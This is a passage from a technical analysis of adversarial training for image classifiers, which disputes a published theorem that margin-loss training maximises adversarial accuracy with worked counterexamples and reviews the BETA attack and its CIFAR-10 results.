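So the largest adversarial accuracy inside the box is also the largest over all parameters, however small $E$ is. The argument can fail for architectures with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, because shrinking the weights changes their relative sizes.

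The rescaling shrinks the margin loss by the factor $c^D$, along with the logits. Without the box, the classifier could lower a negative average worst-case margin loss indefinitely by enlarging the last layer, and the game would have no equilibrium. An equilibrium network with a negative average has at least one last-layer parameter at the edge of the box, because otherwise the classifier could lower the loss further by enlarging that layer slightly.

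### From the margin loss to adversarial accuracy

To connect the equilibrium with adversarial accuracy, Gao and colleagues define another game with the same players, choices and order of play, but a payoff based on the loss

$$
L_A(z,y) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } L_{\mathrm{cw}}(z,y) \ge 0,\\
-1 & \text{if } L_{\mathrm{cw}}(z,y) < 0.
\end{cases}
$$

The classifier receives −1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error or a tie. We call this the accuracy game, with payoff $\varphi_a$, and the game with the margin loss the margin game, with payoff $\varphi_{\mathrm{cw}}$.

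Lemma 4.1 states that if the attacker plays a best attack in the accuracy game, the payoff is minus the network's adversarial accuracy. An example contributes −1 exactly when the network is correct at every point within the attack radius, because otherwise the attacker would choose a point that gives 0. In the toy example with the threshold at 0.50, the contributions are −1, 0, 0 and −1, which average −0.5, so the adversarial accuracy is 50%. An equilibrium of the accuracy game is therefore, by definition, a network with the largest adversarial accuracy. It remains to show that an equilibrium of the margin game is also an equilibrium of the accuracy game.

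Because $L_A$ is discontinuous, the existence of a best attack in the accuracy game needs a separate proof, given in Lemma 4.2. By the sign property, the reachable point with the highest margin loss is always a best attack, because it is misclassified if any reachable point is, and otherwise all reachable points are equally good for the attacker.

Lemma 4.3 is meant to close the gap between the games. Its proof begins by showing that every best attack in the margin game is also a best attack in the accuracy game. This holds because $L_A$ never falls when the margin loss rises. The reverse is not true, as the toy classifier at threshold 0.50 illustrates:

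| Input | Right class | Best shift in the margin game | Best shifts in the accuracy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | +0.10 | any from −0.10 to +0.10 |
| 0.45 | 1 | +0.10 | any from +0.05 to +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | 2 | −0.10 | any from −0.10 to +0.10 |

Let $\Gamma_{\mathrm{cw}}$ be the set of pairs of a network and a best attack on it in the margin game, and let $\Gamma_a$ be the corresponding set for the accuracy game. Every best attack on a network in the margin game is also a best attack on it in the accuracy game, so $\Gamma_{\mathrm{cw}} \subseteq \Gamma_a$.

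The proof then shows that $\varphi_a$ takes the same values on both sets. In the accuracy game, every best attack on a given network has a payoff of minus the network's adversarial accuracy, so replacing one with a best attack from the margin game leaves $\varphi_a$ unchanged. In the table, moving 0.45 by 0.10 instead of 0.05 raises the margin loss from 0 to 0.10, but the example counts as one error either way. The lowest value of $\varphi_a$ is therefore the same on the smaller set as on the larger one.

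Up to this point the proof is sound, but it has shown only that the margin loss suits the attacker.

### The last step of Lemma 4.3

The proof concludes that the equilibrium of the margin game minimises $\varphi_a$ over $\Gamma_{\mathrm{cw}}$, and hence over $\Gamma_a$. This is the step to examine. By definition, the equilibrium satisfies

$$
(\theta^*,A^*) \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{(\theta,A)\in\Gamma_{\mathrm{cw}}} \varphi_{\mathrm{cw}}(\theta,A),
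$$

while the conclusion requires

$$
(\theta^*,A^*) \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{(\theta,A)\in\Gamma_{\mathrm{cw}}} \varphi_a(\theta,A).
$$

The two lines have different payoffs. The equality of values shows that any network that attains the largest adversarial accuracy also appears in $\Gamma_{\mathrm{cw}}$, paired with a margin-loss attack. But so does every other network in the box, so this does not identify the network with the lowest average margin loss. Nothing earlier in the proof relates the minimiser of one payoff to that of the other, and the step is false in general.

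The proof also never uses the size of the margin loss. If it were valid, it would hold for the cube of the margin loss too, although the cube can rank networks differently.

Theorem 4.4 follows from the lemmas in two lines. Lemma 4.3 makes the margin-loss equilibrium $\theta^*_{\mathrm{cw}}$ an equilibrium of the accuracy game, and Lemma 4.1 turns its payoff into adversarial accuracy. With $\mathrm{AA}$ for adversarial accuracy, the theorem states that

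$$
\mathrm{AA}(\theta^*_{\mathrm{cw}}) \ge \mathrm{AA}(\theta) \quad \text{for every network } \theta \text{ of the same structure.}
$$

The claim sets no condition on the data, the architecture or the attack radius. Gao and colleagues say it shows that an optimally robust classifier exists and explains theoretically why adversarial training is among the most effective defences. Even a correct proof would support that explanation only for training on the margin loss, while adversarial training usually uses cross-entropy.

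### Raising ordinary accuracy without losing robustness

Gao and colleagues also ask whether a network with the largest adversarial accuracy can become more accurate on unaltered inputs. For a finite data set, the network's parameters can usually change slightly without lowering its adversarial accuracy. By Proposition 5.1, all networks close enough to an optimal one are also optimal, so the best networks fill a region of parameter space. To prove this, they assume that trained parameters are random values, which rules out exact ties.

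The assumption is unnecessary. If a network is correct everywhere within the attack radius of an example, its worst-case margin loss there is strictly negative and stays negative under a small enough change of the parameters. After such a change, the network therefore still gets right under attack every example it got right before. It can't get more right, because its adversarial accuracy was already the largest possible.

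In the toy example, the largest adversarial accuracy is 75%. Under attack, the input 0.45 is classified correctly only if the threshold is above 0.55, and the input 0.60 only if it is below 0.50, so no threshold gets both right. Every threshold between 0.30 and 0.50 achieves 75%. With no attacker, thresholds between 0.30 and 0.45 get three of the four inputs right, while those between 0.45 and 0.50 get all four.

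Gao and colleagues tested how much room for improvement this training leaves in real networks. They trained two small convolutional networks, with three and four hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 using the margin loss at radius 8/255. They then retrained each one on unaltered images with an ordinary training objective, limiting the change in the parameters to 1%, 2% or 3%. The table gives percentages of 50,000 images.

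| | After margin-loss training | Change up to 1% | Up to 2% | Up to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, accuracy | 45.72 | 46.76 | 46.81 | 46.83 |
| Network 1, adversarial accuracy | 29.02 | 29.00 | 28.98 | 28.96 |
| Network 2, accuracy | 72.16 | 75.28 | 75.34 | 75.41 |
| Network 2, adversarial accuracy | 40.08 | 40.08 | 40.04 | 40.06 |

Accuracy rose by 1.11 percentage points for the smaller network and 3.25 for the larger one (the paper's text gives 2.252, which doesn't match its table). The larger network correctly classified 1,626 more images, and its adversarial accuracy never fell by more than 22 images. Most of the improvement came with the first 1% of change.

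These results support the proposition about spare room, but they don't test Theorem 4.4. The paper relies on that theorem when it describes the starting networks as having maximal adversarial accuracy. All the networks in the table were first trained on the margin loss, with none trained on cross-entropy or another loss for comparison. A higher adversarial accuracy from another loss in the same architecture would have been evidence against the theorem, but not conclusive evidence, because gradient descent may not have found the minimum of the margin loss.

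When the accuracy on unaltered inputs matters, a trainer can also add the ordinary loss, multiplied by a small positive number $\lambda$, to the average worst-case loss. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss and $N(\theta)$ the average loss on unaltered inputs. If $\theta_s$ minimises $R$ and $\theta_t$ minimises $R+\lambda N$, then

$$
R(\theta_s) \le R(\theta_t), \qquad R(\theta_t)+\lambda N(\theta_t) \le R(\theta_s)+\lambda N(\theta_s).
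$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $N(\theta_t) \le N(\theta_s)$. As measured by the loss, the combined objective therefore never does worse on unaltered inputs and never does better under attack. Proposition 5.3 shows that $\theta_t$ also never has higher adversarial accuracy than $\theta_s$. Unlike the two loss inequalities, this result depends on Theorem 4.4.

### Three orders of play

With a finite data set, the attacker only has to choose one altered copy of each example, and the set of possible choices is compact. Gao and colleagues use this simpler setting to compare three games with the same payoff. The classifier moves first in one game, the attacker moves first in another, and in the third they move simultaneously and may choose at random. A theorem by Glicksberg guarantees that the third game has an equilibrium. The payoff is highest, and so worst for the classifier, when the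 classifier moves first, and lowest when the attacker does. The payoff in simultaneous play lies between these two, though the values can be equal.

A game with two networks and two attacks shows how the values can differ. The paper's matrix contains a number $a$ between 0 and 1, here set to 1/2. The classifier chooses a row to minimize the payoff, and the attacker chooses a column to maximize it.

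| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Network 2 | −1 | 0 |

If the classifier moves first, the attacker answers network 1 with attack 1 and network 2 with attack 2, and the payoff is 0 in both cases. If the attacker moves first, attack 1 lets the classifier reach −1 with network 2, and attack 2 lets it reach only −1/2 with network 1. The attacker therefore chooses attack 2, and the payoff is −1/2.

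If the classifier and attacker choose simultaneously, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Against attack 1 the classifier prefers network 2, and against network 2 the attacker prefers attack 2. Against attack 2 the classifier prefers network 1, and against network 1 the attacker returns to attack 1. Suppose instead that the classifier chooses network 1 with probability $p$. The expected payoff is $-(1-p)$ under attack 1 and $-p/2$ under attack 2, and both equal $-1/3$ at $p = 2/3$. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability $1/3$, the classifier can do no better than this value.

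If we read the payoff as minus the share of correct predictions, the best single network gets nothing right under attack, while a random choice between the two networks gets a third right on average. A random choice among networks can therefore do better than the best single one. This gain disappears, and the payoff returns to 0, if the attacker learns which network the classifier drew and then chooses an attack.

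Theorem 4.4 compares only single networks, so even if it were true, a random mixture of networks could still do better than the network trained on the margin loss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of mixtures and leave practical methods for using them to future research.

The game with the attacker as leader instead concerns whether an optimal attack exists against a whole class of networks. The attacker fixes the altered examples before the classifier chooses its parameters. In equilibrium, the attacker's examples maximize the lowest loss that any network in the class can achieve on them. Some networks may be more vulnerable to other alterations, but no other set of altered examples guarantees a higher loss against every network in the class.

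### Later versions of the claim

The paper appeared in *Acta Mathematica Scientia* in 2022. *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Gao, Yu and Liu, 2023), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, repeated the claim without adding any condition. It also included a result that robust memorisation is NP-hard for certain networks.

*Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) applies the idea to data poisoning. The attacker moves first, making imperceptible changes to the training images, and the classifier then trains on them. The attacker's goal is to make the trained network do badly on clean test images. According to a remark in the paper, the margin loss yields an equilibrium with the most powerful poisoning attack, as in the 2022 work, where the most powerful attack is the one that gives the classifier the lowest test accuracy.

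In the full statement in the paper's proofs, Liu and colleagues replace the margin loss with a loss that is −1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, in order to lower the accuracy "exactly". The attacker's payoff is then the test accuracy, so the proof no longer has to derive a result about accuracy from the average margin loss. This avoids the doubtful step in Lemma 4.3 without repairing it.

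The discrete loss also makes existence harder to prove. As the parameters approach a limit, a correct prediction can turn into a tie, so accuracy can drop suddenly at the limit but cannot jump up. This property, called lower semicontinuity, helps the poisoning attacker, who wants the lowest accuracy. If a sequence of the attacker's choices has accuracies approaching the lowest value, the accuracy at the limit cannot be higher. The property doesn't help in finding a classifier with the highest adversarial accuracy, because accuracies may approach the highest value and then drop at the limit. With a finite set of $N$ examples, some network does attain the largest adversarial accuracy, because only $N+1$ values are possible, but the discrete loss has no useful slope for gradient descent to reach it. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used a bounded variant of cross-entropy for the attacker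 instead of the discrete loss or the margin loss.

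## A counterexample to the claim

The last step of Lemma 4.3 fails for a single-layer network and five examples. The equilibrium of Gao and colleagues' game minimises the average worst-case margin loss, but Theorem 4.4 needs it to minimise the average of the discrete loss $L_A$, which is −1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. On these five examples, the two averages have different minimisers. Under attack, the network trained on the margin loss classifies three of the five examples correctly, while another network with the same structure classifies all five correctly.

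### Where the proof changes payoffs

The margin loss and $L_A$ agree on the best attack for each input, but they can disagree about which network has the lower average.

Suppose that network P has worst-case margin losses of −0.7, −0.7, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 on five examples, and that network Q has −0.2 on each. The average is −0.30 for P and −0.20 for Q, so P is better by margin loss. Replacing every loss $L$ with $e^L$ doesn't change the attacker's best point for any input, but the averages become 0.838 for P and 0.819 for Q, so Q is now better. Q is also better under $L_A$, where the averages are −0.6 for P and −1 for Q.

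The theorem of Le and colleagues on rankings has a counterpart for any pair of losses. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses a result from utility theory to show that two losses rank all randomised classifiers the same way on every distribution only if one loss is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The margin loss and $L_A$ are not related in this way.

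P and Q can also belong to one class of networks with a fixed structure, with P the best in the whole class by the margin loss.

### Five examples on a line

Let each input be a number between 0 and 1. Three examples of class 2 lie at 0.2, two examples of class 1 lie at 0.8, and the attack radius is 0.1. The network has one linear layer with two logits,

$$
z_1 = w_1x + b_1, \qquad z_2 = w_2x + b_2,
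$$

and each of the four parameters lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Only the difference of the logits matters, so write

$$
g(x) = z_1 - z_2 = wx + b, \qquad -1 \le w \le 1, \quad -1 \le b \le 1.
$$

The network predicts class 1 where $g$ is positive and class 2 where it is negative. The margin loss is $g(x)$ on a class 2 example and $-g(x)$ on a class 1 example.

For positive $w$, the attacker moves the class 2 inputs up to 0.3 and the class 1 inputs down to 0.7. The average worst-case margin loss is therefore

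$$
R(w,b) = \frac{3(0.3w+b) - 2(0.7w+b)}{5} = -0.1w + 0.2b .
$$

For negative $w$, the attacker moves the inputs the other way, to 0.1 and 0.9, and the same calculation gives $-0.3w + 0.2b$. This is larger than $0.2b$, the value at $w=0$, so a negative slope never lowers the loss. The margin loss is smallest only at $w=1$ and $b=-1$, which gives network P, $g(x) = x - 1$. Network Q is $g(x) = x - 0.5$.

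| Network | Worst-case loss, class 2 (three examples) | Worst-case loss, class 1 (two examples) | Average margin loss | Average $L_A$ | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = x - 1$ | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.6 | 60% |
| $g = x - 0.5$ | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −1.0 | 100% |

The selected network predicts class 2 at every point the attacker can reach. It misclassifies the class 1 inputs even without an attack, so its ordinary accuracy is also 60%.

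Q is not an unlucky choice of rival. A network that gets all five examples right under attack must have $0.3w + b < 0$ and $0.7w + b > 0$. These conditions force $w$ to be positive and $b$ to exceed $-0.7w$, so

$$
R(w,b) > -0.1w - 0.14w = -0.24w \ge -0.24 .
$$

Every fully robust network in the class therefore has a margin loss more than 0.06 above that of $x-1$, so Theorem 4.4 is false for this class and this data.

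### Larger boxes and other architectures

The counterexample still holds in a larger parameter box. If $w$ and $b$ may range from $-M$ to $M$, the minimiser is $g(x) = M(x-1)$, which makes the same predictions as before. Its average loss is $-0.3M$, while that of every fully robust network is above $-0.24M$, so the gap grows with $M$.

The shape of the box matters. With separate limits, $W$ for the slope and $B$ for the bias, the minimiser is $g(x) = Wx - B$, which is fully robust exactly when $B$ lies between $0.3W$ and $0.7W$. Halving only the bias limit would change the selected network to $x - 0.5$. Gao and colleagues use one limit for all parameters, but the data give no reason to prefer that convention over another, and the largest adversarial accuracy is 100% under both.

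Adding a hidden layer doesn't rescue the theorem either. Take one hidden unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(ux+a)$, two linear outputs, and all parameters between −1 and 1. The difference of the logits is $vh + c$, with $v$ and $c$ between −2 and 2, and on the same five examples

$$
R \ge \frac{v\,\big(3h(0.3) - 2h(0.7)\big) + c}{5} \ge \frac{-3-2}{5} = -1,
$$

because the expression in the large brackets never exceeds 1.5 in size. Only $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with $v = c = -2$ reaches −1. That network always predicts class 2, for an adversarial accuracy of 60%. With $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)$, $v = 2$ and $c = -0.4$, the network is right on all five under attack, but its average loss is only −0.40.

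All these networks have linear outputs. In Gao and colleagues' paper, the formula for a layer applies ReLU to every layer, including the last, but their proof that the logits change at most in proportion to the parameters treats the last layer as linear. The difference affects the example. With ReLU on both outputs, no hidden layer and parameters between −1 and 1, minimizing the margin loss on the five examples gives $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which make no errors.

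The failure returns if we remove one of the class 1 examples, leaving three examples of class 2 at 0.2 and one of class 1 at 0.8. The network just described has an average loss of −0.55 and an adversarial accuracy of 100%. Replacing its second logit with the constant 1 lowers the average loss to −0.60, but it also lowers adversarial accuracy to 75% because the class 1 example fails.

No fully robust network has an average loss as low as −0.60. Let $m_2$ and $m_1$ be the worst-case margins on the two classes. Each logit can change by at most 0.4 between 0.3 and 0.7, so the difference of the logits can change by at most 0.8, and $m_1 + m_2 \le 0.8$. A fully robust network has $m_1 > 0$, so $m_2 < 0.8$ and $3m_2 + m_1 = 2m_2 + (m_1 + m_2) < 2.4$. The average loss, $-(3m_2 + m_1)/4$, is therefore above −0.60. The theorem fails under either reading of the architecture.

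### Extra margin pays for errors

Lowering the bias step by step from network Q to network P shows the cause. The slope $w$ is 1 throughout.

| Bias $b$ | Worst-case loss, class 2 | Worst-case loss, class 1 | Average | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 100% |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.22 | 100% |
| −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.24 | 60% |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.26 | 60% |
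| −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 60% |

Each reduction of 0.1 raises the margin by 0.1 on three examples and lowers it by 0.1 on two. The three were already safe, so their extra margin adds nothing to accuracy, but it counts fully toward the average. At −0.7 the class 1 examples tie and become errors. The average has no kink there, because the margin loss has the same slope on both sides of zero. Gradient descent started at the fully robust network would move directly out of the robust region.

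Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, found the same failure in ordinary training, with no attacker. They studied the "unhinged" loss, which is 1 minus the margin. With two classes, it differs from the margin loss only by the constant 1, so both have the same minimisers. van Rooyen and colleagues had proposed it because random label flips don't change which linear classifier minimises it. They observed that its unlimited reward for confident correct answers can offset the penalty for confident errors. This helps when labels are noisy, because a flipped label makes a confident correct answer look like a confident error.

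In one version of Long and Servedio's example, a quarter of the data lies at $(1, 0)$, a quarter near $(0.05, 1)$ and half at $(0.05, -0.10)$, all labeled positive. A classifier with weight vector $v$ and no bias predicts "positive" when $v \cdot x > 0$. The vector $(1,0)$ classifies every example correctly. Training with the unhinged loss instead gives a positive multiple of the average example, which is about $(0.29, 0.20)$. This vector gives the third point a negative score, so it misclassifies half the data.

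The example also works with an attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.04. The worst-case loss of every example then rises by 0.04 times the length of $v$, so the direction that minimizes the loss stays the same. The vector $(1,0)$ still classifies every example correctly, because every example lies at least 0.05 from its boundary. Its adversarial accuracy is therefore 100%, compared with 50% for the direction that minimizes the loss.

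The failure does not require unequal classes. If every point $x$ in this data is given a mirror image $-x$ with the label "negative", the two classes have equal weight and the average loss of each $v$ stays the same. Allowing a bias does not fix the problem. The bias cancels out of the average, so the margin loss does not determine it, and no bias can classify both $(0.05, -0.10)$ and its mirror image correctly while $v$ gives the former a negative score. At least a quarter of the data is still misclassified. The points far from the origin outweigh the others in the average because of their distance, just as the class 2 examples on the line do because there are more of them.

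A linear classifier trained this way depends only on averages of the data. As van Rooyen and colleagues note, it is equivalent to a nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an input with the average of each class. Changing the bound on the length of $v$ changes the size of the scores but not their sign. Pelckmans, Suykens and Moor (2007) proposed maximising the average margin before either paper, in *A Risk Minimization Principle for a Class of Parzen Estimators*. They obtained simple classifiers similar to the Parzen window, which scores an input by its similarity to the training examples.

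Such classifiers often work. On three of the four benchmark data sets that van Rooyen and colleagues tabulate in their main text, the unhinged loss had the same error on clean labels as the hinge loss, a standard loss that stops rewarding margins beyond 1. On the fourth, its error was 19%, against 5% for the hinge loss. In these tests, they tuned the classification threshold after training to get the best training accuracy. This step would fix the five-point example, where only the bias is wrong, but not the mirrored one.

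Losses with a floor can have the same problem. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that, for convex losses in general, minimising the loss may not find a good linear predictor even when one with few errors exists. On the five examples, the results for cross-entropy and a clipped margin loss depend on how each loss treats margins that are already safe.

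### What survives and what falls

Most of the 2022 paper does not depend on the faulty step.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An equilibrium exists (Theorem 3.5) | Holds |
| The equilibrium network is the most robust one as measured by average worst-case loss (Remark 3.6) | Holds, if the attacker's shift may depend on the label |
| A best attack under the margin loss finds an error whenever one is within reach | Holds |
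| Networks close to one with the largest adversarial accuracy also have it, on finite data (Proposition 5.1) | Holds |
| Adding the ordinary loss never hurts the loss on unaltered inputs and never improves the loss under attack (Proposition 5.3) | Holds |
| The payoffs of the three orders of play (Proposition 6.2) | Holds |
| The margin-loss equilibrium is an equilibrium of the accuracy game (Lemma 4.3) | False |
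| It has the largest adversarial accuracy (Theorem 4.4, Remark 4.5) | False |
| Adding the ordinary loss never raises adversarial accuracy (Proposition 5.3) | False |

The false part of Proposition 5.3 loses its proof along with Theorem 4.4, but it could still have been true for another reason. A variation on the five examples rules that out. Give each input two equal coordinates, so that the class 2 examples lie at $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the class 1 examples at $(0.8, 0.8)$. Let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.21, and let $g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ now denote the two slopes of $g$ and all three numbers lie between −1 and 1. For slopes that are not negative, the average margin losses under attack and on unaltered inputs are

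$$
R = 0.01(w_1+w_2) + 0.2b, \qquad N = -0.2(w_1+w_2) + 0.2b .
$$

Negative slopes make both larger. Minimising $R$ alone gives $g = -1$, a network that predicts class 2 for every input and has an adversarial accuracy of 60%. Minimising $R + 0.1N$ gives $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, because the combined coefficient of each slope is $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$. This network classifies all five examples correctly under attack.

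The two inequalities about the losses hold, as they must, with $R$ rising from −0.20 to −0.18 and $N$ falling from −0.20 to −0.60. But adversarial accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. Mixing in some ordinary training can therefore make a network more robust than training on the worst case alone, even when both minimisations are exact.

Liu and colleagues' remark that the margin loss yields the most powerful poisoning attack depends on the same inference in reverse. A poisoner wants the victim's average margin loss on clean test data to be high. On the five unaltered examples, that average is −0.40 for $x-1$ and −0.30 for $x-0.5$, so a poisoner who could steer the victim to either network would choose $x-0.5$, even though it makes no errors.

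### Two smaller gaps

The attacker's shift $A(x)$ does not depend on the label, but Gao and colleagues choose the worst shift for each label separately in their proof. Suppose the only input is 0.5, the two labels are equally likely, the radius is 0.1 and $g(x) = wx+b$. Any single shift raises the margin loss for one label by as much as it lowers it for the other, so the payoff is 0 for every network. Adversarial training uses the worst point for each label separately, so its objective is $0.1|w|$, which is smallest at $w = 0$. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their later game by writing the shift as $A(x,y)$.

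The omission is harmless for adversarial accuracy. The regions where each class has the strictly highest logit are open and disjoint, and the set of points within the attack radius is connected. So either one class has the strictly highest logit at all of these points, or some point has a tie for the highest logit. A tie counts as an error whatever the label, so the attacker can use the same shift for every label.

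The remaining gap is that, outside finite data sets, there may be no network that attains the largest adversarial accuracy. Suppose half of the probability is on class 2 at 0.2 and the other half is spread evenly over class 1 inputs between 0.4 and 0.8, with the same radius of 0.1 and the same linear network as in the five-point example. If the network switches from class 2 to class 1 at a threshold of 0.31, only the class 1 inputs up to 0.41 fail, and adversarial accuracy is 98.75%. Moving the threshold down towards 0.30 brings the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. At exactly 0.30, the attacker can push every class 2 input to a tie, and the accuracy drops to 50%. No network with this structure reaches 100%, so none satisfies the inequality of Theorem 4.4, whichever loss it is trained on.

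Whether a best classifier exists is a hard question even when the classifier can be any function. Without an attacker, one can build the best classifier by choosing the more probable label at each input. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) explains that this fails under attack because the loss at one input depends on the predictions at all the points around it, so a proof has to deal with the pattern of predictions across the whole input space.

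## The case for giving attacker and classifier different losses

The margin loss guides an attacker correctly but can misrank networks. Robey and colleagues propose using it only for the attacker, while the classifier minimises an upper bound on the error, such as cross-entropy:

$$
\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(z_\theta(x^*),y\big)\Big]
\quad\text{where}\quad
x^* \in \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L_{\mathrm{cw}}\big(z_\theta(x'),y\big).
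$$

A game is zero-sum if one player always loses what the other gains. Ordinary adversarial training is zero-sum because the attacker maximizes the same loss function that the classifier minimizes, usually cross-entropy. In the proposed game, the attacker can raise the margin loss while lowering the cross-entropy, so the game is not zero-sum.

The change matters only with three or more classes. With two classes, cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+e^{L_{\mathrm{cw}}})$, which increases with the margin loss. Maximizing either loss therefore leads the attacker to the same point, and the proposal is the same as ordinary adversarial training on cross-entropy.

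### An attacker misled by cross-entropy

Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two ten-class outputs, similar to those in the earlier 1,000-class example. Output A assigns probability 0.11 to the right class, 0.09 to one wrong class and 0.10 to each of the other eight. Its prediction is correct, and its cross-entropy is 2.21. Output B assigns 0.49 to the right class, 0.51 to one wrong class and zero to the rest. Its prediction is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses A, even though only B is an error.

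The paper calls these vectors logits but computes the loss as if they were probabilities. The conclusion also holds if they are logits, since the cross-entropies are then 2.29 for A and 1.93 for B, and the margin losses are −0.01 for A and 0.02 for B.

The two vectors alone don't show that one network can produce both outputs from the same input. An appendix to the paper gives a case where this kind of conflict arises, using a linear classifier with two inputs and the logits $z_1=-x_2$, $z_2=-x_1$ and $z_3=x_1$. The example is $(0,-1)$, its correct class is 1, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

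| The attacker maximises | Point chosen | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.20) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Margin loss | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The cross-entropy attacker uses the whole budget to lower the right class's logit. This narrows the gap to both wrong classes, but the right class still has the highest logit. The margin attacker uses part of the budget to raise class 3's logit, at the expense of class 2, and class 3 ends up highest. Each attacker has found the exact maximum of its own loss, so a better search would not help the cross-entropy attacker.

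### Proposition 1 and the BETA attack

Proposition 1 of the paper is the sign property again, except that a tie doesn't count as an error. For a single example and a fixed network, let

$$
(j^*,x^*) \in \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{j\neq y,\;x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} \big(z_j(x')-z_y(x')\big).
$$

Then $x^*$ also maximises the 0-1 loss, so the attacker can use a continuous objective without weakening the attack. Robey and colleagues credit Gowal and colleagues with a similar result for linear functions.

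The proposition leads directly to an attack called BETA, short for "best targeted attack":

1. For each wrong class, start from a random image within the attack radius.
2. For each wrong class $j$, take a step that raises $z_j-z_y$, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop or Adam. Then move any pixel value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
3. Repeat the second step a fixed number of times.
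4. Keep the altered image with the largest $z_j-z_y$.

BETA adversarial training runs this attack on each training image, computes the cross-entropy at the altered image the attack returns, and adjusts the parameters to lower that cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the attack produces nine altered images for every training image and discards eight. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes this waste as a limitation.

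The paper also describes a smoothed version that trains on all nine images, giving the image for class $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{\mu(z_j-z_y)}$ for a constant $\mu>0$. This smoothing replaces the largest margin loss with an upper bound, not a lower bound as Robey and colleagues say. With $\mu=1$ and all nine differences $z_j-z_y$ equal to −0.1, the smoothed maximum is $\ln 9-0.1$, or about 2.1, even though every wrong class scores below the right one. The mistake doesn't weaken the attack, which still maximises each difference separately. The paper's result tables cover only the unsmoothed version.

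### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues first tested BETA as an attack on nine robust models published between 2021 and 2023, at radius 8/255. BETA used 30 steps from one starting point, while AutoAttack used four attacks, 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy under BETA was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA was about five times as fast.

These results support attacking the wrong classes one at a time, but they are weaker evidence for the margin loss in particular. AutoAttack's targeted attack, which uses the DLR loss, also ran with 30 steps and one starting point. It tied with BETA on one model and beat it by up to 0.13 points on the other eight.

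The second test compared training methods on ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers. The baselines were PGD, the repeated-step training of Mądry and colleagues, and two variants of it. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on clean and altered images, and MART gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. For each method, the table compares the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images during training, with the last one. Adversarial accuracy here is the lowest accuracy, in percent, under any of five attacks.

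| Training method | Attack steps in training | Accuracy on unaltered images, best checkpoint | Adversarial accuracy, best checkpoint | Adversarial accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART | 10 | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA | 5 | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA | 10 | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA | 20 | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

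At the best checkpoints, ten-step BETA was about as robust as the other three methods and more accurate on unaltered images. Its clearest advantage was at the end of training. The other methods showed robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy on test images peaks and then falls during training. Under the ten-step PGD attack alone, they lost 5.5 to 8.0 points between the best and last checkpoints, while the BETA-trained networks lost 0.3 to 1.3.

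The size of the advantage depends on the attack. The last PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 39.45% under a 40-step PGD attack but 42.62% under APGD, an adaptive version that is normally stronger. Measured by APGD alone, its accuracy was only 1.7 points below that of its best checkpoint.

Robey and colleagues attribute the absence of robust overfitting to the separate losses. Their experiment can't establish this, because BETA also searches each wrong class separately. It takes ten steps for each of nine wrong classes, or 90 attack steps per image, compared with 10 for PGD. A fair test would give a cross-entropy attacker the same number of steps and a separate search for each class. The theory doesn't establish it either, because robust overfitting is a difference between training and test images, while Proposition 1 is about a single image and doesn't address how well training carries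 over to new ones.

### A gradient term that no longer vanishes

Separate losses also complicate the classifier's update. When the parameters change, the attacker's best point $x^*$ may move too, so the slope of the classifier's loss has two parts:

$$
\frac{d}{d\theta}L_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(\theta,x^*(\theta)\big)
= \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{ce}}}{\partial\theta}
+ \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{ce}}}{\partial x^*}\,\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}.
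$$

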